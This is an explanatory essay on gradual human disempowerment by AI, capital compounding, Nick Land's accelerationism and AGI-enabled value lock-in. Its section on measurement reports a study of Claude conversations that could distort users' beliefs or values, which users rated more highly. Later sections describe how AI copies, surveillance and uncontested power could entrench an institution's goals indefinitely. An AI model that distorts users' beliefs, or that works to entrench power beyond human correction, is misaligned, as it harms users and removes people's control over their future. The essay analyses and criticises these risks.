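Competition favours firms that keep more of what they earn, and payments to owners reduce what a firm keeps just as wages do. Suppose two automated farms each start with 75 sacks and make a profit of 25 in the first year. One pays 15 of this to its owners and grows by 13% a year, while the other pays out nothing and grows by 33%. If those rates continue, the second farm will be about five times as large as the first after ten years. The same thing happened with Dora and Emil, except that here the winner has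 no owner who benefits.

Pueyo presents this as a thought experiment that assumes technology has hardly any limits and governments hardly interfere. In practice, shareholders can usually replace directors who never pay them anything, and somebody would have to set up the ownerless farm. Pueyo also suggests that human work might survive because machines need minerals that are getting scarcer, while human bodies are made of elements that are easy to find and recycle.

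### Ownership, votes and loyal machines

People could keep their property and their votes even if they lost their jobs. Pensioners already live this way. They do little paid work, but governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway's oil fund shows that a whole population can also share in wealth it didn't earn by working.

In reply, Kulveit and colleagues cite the landed aristocracy, which lost power during the Industrial Revolution despite its capital. The example fits relative disempowerment best, because many aristocrats stayed rich. Pensioners aren't a perfect comparison either, since they have working children and most voters expect to be pensioners one day.

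Property and votes are also legal rights, so their value depends on the people or machines that enforce them. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law as well as obey it. A shareholder whose company withheld her dividend might then have to rely on an AI judge applying a statute that another AI had drafted. Kolt doesn't think this has to end badly, and hopes people and AI systems will reshape the law together in a way that preserves or even strengthens human agency.

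The quality of the AI itself may matter more. Soon after the paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could cheaply make AI systems do what their designers intend. A bus driver with a loyal AI adviser would have help she has never had before. She could learn that a bill before parliament would weaken her union, find others it would harm and send her representative an amendment the same evening. For much the same reason, Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that is loyal to individual users.

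Kulveit and colleagues also recommend AI delegates that speak for citizens, but they don't think loyal AI is enough. The bus company may have a loyal AI too, with far more computing power. Even if every adviser serves its client perfectly, the clients may still be caught in the same kind of trap as the mill owners who all cut wages and lost their customers. Advisers could help people out of such traps by negotiating agreements that would otherwise take too long to reach. So it matters whether people use AI mainly to compete or to make agreements.

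Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that every feedback Kulveit and colleagues describe makes matters worse, and none counteracts the change. Societies often do counteract change, as when people who lose their jobs organise, vote and strike. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and thinks the conflict might begin before the technology arrives, because people act on what they expect. If so, a forecast of gradual disempowerment might help to prevent what it predicts, as some famine warnings did.

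The Industrial Revolution is a good precedent for this. According to Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, its upheaval led all the advanced economies to build welfare states because they feared socialist revolutions. But the workers those governments feared also ran the factories and filled the armies, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation takes away this kind of power. Jedlička's objection is therefore strong for the early stages of automation but weaker for the later ones, which gives people who want to resist a reason to do so early.

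Carvalho thinks elites who no longer needed workers would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, but he calls the scenario he explores a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome. He contrasts it with the view of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who wrote in 2023 that AI would probably lower many people's wages without creating mass unemployment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades and that more and more human jobs will consist of controlling it. If they are right, the systems will still need people, though for different work.

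### Attempts to measure it

So far, researchers have measured effects on individual users better than effects on whole societies. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In one pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and sent its messages word for word.

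Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

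In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, such risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only mean that different people were submitting ratings. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with these risks more often than average. This second finding is the most relevant to Kulveit and colleagues because it suggests that people may hand over decisions willingly, and that a company guided by its customers' ratings may encourage them to do so.

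Otherwise, the study has little bearing on the large-scale claim. Someone can get excellent advice from Claude and still lose her job and her influence over her government, or believe every conspiracy theory that Claude confirms and remain indispensable to her employer. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also draw this distinction. They suggest one way the two problems might be connected. If people working with AI outcompete people working alone, but produce work that no longer reflects their own values, the economy could drift away from human values while everyone still has a job.

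For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws are becoming. Each of these could change for harmless reasons. For example, a law may become more complicated because it protects more people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for research into a formal framework for clearly defining gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

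Permanent disempowerment is also hard to detect because it has two parts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it as losing both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it, and notes that depending on AI need not lead to either loss. A survey might detect the loss of influence, but whether people could regain it depends on what they could still do if they tried. A ministry that has automated its benefit decisions could test this by returning a few thousand cases to human officials and checking whether they can still decide them.

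## Whether any of the three has a special hold on the future

Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose their influence over the future. Nick Land, the British philosopher whose ideas Carissimo and Korecki borrowed, doubts that people ever had much influence over it. He holds that capitalism and artificial intelligence are a single process, an intelligence building itself out of human societies. In his 1993 essay *Machinic Desire*, he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future".

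Land sets out the reasoning more soberly in *Teleoplexy* (2014), his own word for a tangled kind of purpose. Competition keeps firms on Postone's treadmill of constant improvement, and each better machine makes it easier to build the next. The first owners of power looms only wanted to sell cheaper cloth, but two centuries later the same competition has produced machines that write software. In hindsight, this history seems to have been heading for machine intelligence all along. Lê, in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, describes this as a reversal of means and ends, in which people build machines to get things they want and competition turns improving the machines into the goal.

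In *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, Tyler explains that Land borrows the term "teleonomy" for systems that behave as if they had a goal but need no conscious intention. The usual example is the eye, which looks designed for seeing even though natural selection has no foresight. Put this way, Land's idea is close to Marx's automatic subject and doesn't require any effect to come before its cause.

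But Land sometimes goes further, as when he told Lê that "capitalism has already taken the future and is flowing back to us". In the same conversation he was much less sure about any particular century. He thinks that most societies have held capitalism back, and that China was extremely good at doing so. In his account, capitalism started in northern Italy because its city states couldn't agree, so an engineer whom one city turned away could sell his machine to its enemy. Land also criticises libertarians for forgetting that property rights last only as long as some political authority allows them. He compares the puzzle to Calvinism, in which God has already settled the outcome but believers still have to act, and says that the Calvinists never solved it either.

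These concessions weaken the claim that capital has a special hold on the future. If states can contain capitalism when they coordinate, its future depends on whether they coordinate. The literal version of Land's claim is also impossible to test, because a data centre that gets built would count as evidence of the future at work, and one that a government blocks would count as evidence of containment.

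### Hyperstition and its critics

Land and his colleagues in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group at Warwick University in the 1990s, coined the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that helps make itself real. A recent example is the "metaverse", a word Neal Stephenson invented for a virtual world in his 1992 novel *Snow Crash*. Some engineers who read the novel tried to build such a world, and in 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and spent tens of billions of dollars on it. The novel influenced what a large company built, but few people have wanted to spend time there.

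The critic Benjamin Noys coined the term "accelerationism" as a criticism of theories like Land's. His definition, quoted in e-flux, calls them an exotic variant of *la politique du pire*, the belief that things have to get worse before they can get better. Tyler adds that Land's vocabulary hides the things a history of capitalism should explain, such as labour, law and colonial violence. Noys mainly objects to welcoming the process, so one could agree with him and still think Land describes it correctly. Tyler's criticism is more damaging to the description itself, because if Land leaves out the courts and the police, he can easily make capital look self-sufficient.

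The philosopher Reza Negarestani, who once followed Land, now denies that capitalism is the final form of history, because people can give one another reasons and revise the rules they live by. Lê's earlier review, *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), defends Land against him. Negarestani's argument establishes that people could change the rules, but owners who understand exactly how a slump works may still be unable to stop it. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, raises a more practical objection, that the climate crisis threatens the process Land expects to continue.

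Several ideas in Land's claim make sense even if the future has no influence on the present. The simplest is that people act now on what they expect to happen later.

### Spending money that nobody has earned yet

The sociologist Jens Beckert calls such beliefs "fictional expectations" in *Imagined Futures* (2016). Investors can't calculate what a new technology will earn in ten years, so they imagine it in some detail and act as if the picture were true, much as a reader goes along with a novel. These expectations are fictional in that sense, but they may still prove correct. Investors also have to persuade other people to put money into the technology.

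Suppose a company is considering a data centre that would cost $10 billion, with chips that last five years. If the company expects it to earn $3 billion a year after running costs, it expects $15 billion over five years and builds. If it expects $1.5 billion a year, it expects only $7.5 billion and doesn't build. The land, chips and electricity are the same in both cases. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, much of it in computing for AI.

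non.copyriot's commentary *Nick Land`s Teleoplexia and Capital* finds a similar thought in *Teleoplexy*, where the economy comes to be directed by values that so far exist only as estimates and risks. But the estimates direct it whether or not they are right. In the 1840s British investors put large sums into railways, expecting to get rich. Many lost heavily, and some of the lines Parliament had authorised were never built. If future profits had caused the investment, nobody would have invested in lines that made no profit.

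Investors have an unusual advantage in acting on the future they imagine, because they can raise money against it. The founder of a company can sell shares today in profits she hopes to make in ten years, which a teacher with high hopes for her pupils can't do. States can do something similar by borrowing against future taxes, as William III did through the Bank of England. An AI system has no income of its own to borrow against, so for now this advantage belongs to the companies that own the system. The advantage lasts only as long as other people also expect the future income.

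### The formula on the trading floor

Sometimes acting on a belief makes it true. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a well-documented case in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price up to a certain date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. The formula uses the share's current price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, which is how much its price tends to move.

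An options exchange opened in Chicago the same year, and at first its prices often differed widely from the formula's. Black sold traders sheets of calculated prices, which they carried on to the trading floor. If an option was listed at $5 on the sheet but selling at $6, a trader could sell it, protect himself by buying some of the shares, and expect to make about a dollar. Enough traders did this to push the price towards $5, and by the late 1970s market prices were close to the formula's.

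MacKenzie calls this performativity, because using the theory helped make the market resemble it. He allows that there were other causes. For example, the formula assumes that trading costs nothing, and trading became cheaper over those years, so the formula would have fitted better even if nobody had believed in it.

On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day, which was almost impossible under the formula's assumptions. Since then, traders have charged more than the formula's price for options that pay out in a crash. Option theory may have contributed to its own failure. Many large funds had been following "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from the theory that involved selling as prices fell, and their selling probably made the crash worse. MacKenzie uses the term "counterperformativity" for cases where using a theory makes it less true.

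Beliefs are most easily self-fulfilling when they are about things people decide, such as prices. If everybody believes that a new chip will work, its designers will get plenty of money, but the chip may still overheat. Self-fulfilling beliefs are not unique to capital, since a rumour that a bank is failing can bring it down even if the person who started the rumour has no money. It helps to have listeners, and a central bank or a famous AI company has more of them than most people do, but it can lose them after one bad forecast.

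### How a small share becomes a large one

Compound growth is a more durable advantage. Suppose a family owns 1% of a country's wealth, and the country's total wealth grows by 3% a year. The family's share after a number of years depends on how fast its own fortune grows:

| Years | Fortune grows 5% a year | 4% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 6.8% | 2.6% | 1% |
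| 200 | 47% | 6.9% | 1% |

The first column comes from 1% × (1.05 ÷ 1.03)ᵗ, where t is the number of years. If the family earns 5% a year but spends, loses or pays in tax about two percentage points of that, its fortune grows by 3% a year and its share stops rising.

After about 240 years in the first column, the family would own more than 100% of the country. That is impossible, so the gap between the two growth rates has to close eventually, either because the fortune grows more slowly or because it has become so large that the country's wealth grows at nearly the same rate. In 1772 the philosopher Richard Price calculated that a penny invested at 5% at the birth of Christ would by then have been worth more than 150 million Earths of solid gold, a claim Marx mocked in the third volume of *Capital*. No real investment has grown like this, because wars, taxes, bad investments and extravagant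 heirs interrupt compounding.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove most of these interruptions. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra machines soon become less useful when labour is scarce, just as a person with two hands has little use for a third hammer. If owners double their capital from 100 to 200 and the return drops from 10% to 4%, their income falls from 10 to 8, while wages rise. But robots can use the hammers themselves, so the return might drop only to 9%, and the owners' income would then rise from 10 to 18.

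In that world nearly all income would come from owning things, and ownership is very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it is probably above 0.9, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorest half own 1%. The highest recorded for a country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

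Inequality would keep growing from there if some owners persistently saved more or had access to better investments. Rich investors can already buy into private firms that small savers can't, and the share of American corporate capital in such firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back by working. Most wealth would therefore end up with those who start out richest, save most, take the right amount of risk and manage to restrict what their heirs can do with it.

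Trammell and Patel remark that the American rule requiring foundations to spend 5% of their assets a year would mean little if returns were many times higher. A foundation would still grow quickly under the rule, but its share of all capital would rise only if it grew faster than everyone else's capital. For example, a foundation that earns 30% and spends 5% of its assets grows by about 25%, so its share shrinks if other people's capital grows by 27%.

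### Replies to Trammell and Patel

They propose a high, progressive tax on capital, and want it to be global because investors would otherwise put their new machines elsewhere. A low-tax country would take about a decade to get twice as much capital as a neighbour that started equally rich if the return were 5%, but less than a year if it were 100%.

In a reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, even to 70 or 80%, but argues that a share near 100% requires much more. Unless labour becomes worthless, capital has to keep growing without limit. Investors will keep adding to it only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value a year because better hardware replaces it. With another 3% for waiting, a new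 machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines there already are. This is a demanding requirement, though perhaps less so than it looks, because the progress that makes a machine obsolete also makes its replacement better value for money.

He also thinks the tax would hurt workers. If investors insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means machines must earn 10% before tax. Firms then build fewer of them, and wages fall. This is a serious objection while most people live on wages. It is weaker in the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel have in mind, where people would depend much more on how the government spends the revenue.

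The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants in *Dos Capital* that extreme inequality follows from their assumptions. He objects to their unstated assumptions, especially that people will still own the capital and that courts will respect property rights even when one person claims a galaxy. If AI systems could own property, the best investors among them might end up with everything, as in Pueyo's example of the farm that pays no owners. He quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of relying on property rights against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea.

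Compounding therefore gives an advantage to particular owners who reinvest and have someone to protect them. Capital as a whole gains no advantage when one fortune overtakes another. Voters who still control their government can remove the owners' advantage by taxing away a few percentage points a year.

### Goals that never wear out

Until now, rulers who wanted to determine the long-term future have died and been succeeded by people with their own goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could change this by allowing an institution to pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years.

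The first is to preserve the goals. A law written on paper is open to interpretation, but a computer can store a whole AI system that understands what its makers wanted and can answer questions about new cases. Copying protects the system from decay. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point in the data before the next check. If a computer compares three copies and goes with the majority, it gets that point wrong only if at least two copies fail there, a chance of about three in a million. With seven copies, at least four have to fail, and the chance is about one in 29 billion. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so they should be kept in different locations.

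The second step is to carry out the goals faithfully. Ambition and family ties can draw human officials away from those goals, but AI systems could do all the institution's work, and its founders could test them in advance in thousands of simulated situations. The systems might still change as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for every important decision, explain the situation to it and follow its judgement. It could also give several copies different explanations and let them argue.

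The third step is to stop anyone from interfering. Here Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. It could then keep backups all over the world and watch everyone closely enough to prevent a rebellion. That would leave few threats except aliens and the universe eventually running out of usable energy.

The argument is about what would be possible. Finnveden and colleagues say that perhaps hardly anyone would want an institution whose goals they couldn't change later. They also assume that AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, and that developers can make such systems pursue the intended goals. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows that developers were still far from being able to do this.

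Another weakness of the second step is that preserving an instruction doesn't settle what it means in circumstances its writers never imagined. Suppose the founders decide that all citizens will vote on important matters, and a thousand years later somebody makes a million copies of a digital mind. The institution can ask a fresh copy of the original system whether these minds are citizens, but the answer may depend on how somebody explains the question. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution might have to forbid some kinds of philosophy, or halt technical progress, to be safe from such changes in interpretation. Only an institution without serious rivals could safely do that.

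### How long is long?

The philosopher William MacAskill develops the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), adding that rulers might avoid dying or design the next generation to agree with them. He imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Two countries that don't trust each other could bind themselves to a treaty if both built it into all their military robots. He answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still ends up in one slot. He isn't confident that any of this will happen, but thinks it likely enough to matter.

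MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds the idea of "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenched power gives rulers the means to secure a longer one. For illustration, a regime with a constant 10% risk of falling each decade has about one chance in 38,000 of lasting 1,000 years. If it can halve that risk every decade, its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81%. But if the risk stops falling at 1% a decade, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 31%, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years is only about one in 27,000. Lock-in for millions of years therefore requires a risk very close to zero, and nobody has experience of such a political system.

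Even supporters have found this part of the case hard to establish. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this may be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that any power ruling the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so it couldn't last forever. That is true, but it wouldn't help the people living under that power before then.

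If lock-in proved possible, the AI would enforce a set of goals, and whoever chose them would have a hold on the future that no other actor has ever had. That would most likely be a government, a company or an alliance that had already beaten its rivals. No one is in that position now, so people still have time to prevent it. MacAskill's series *Better Futures* discusses preventing autocracy after AGI and making commitments explicitly temporary. For example, a treaty might lapse after 20 years unless both sides renewed it.

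Lock-in would also end the process Land describes. In his account, capitalism escapes control because rivals can't agree to stop it. A locked-in institution could keep markets if its founders wanted them, but it can't have rivals, so it would have to stop any firm from growing powerful enough to threaten it.
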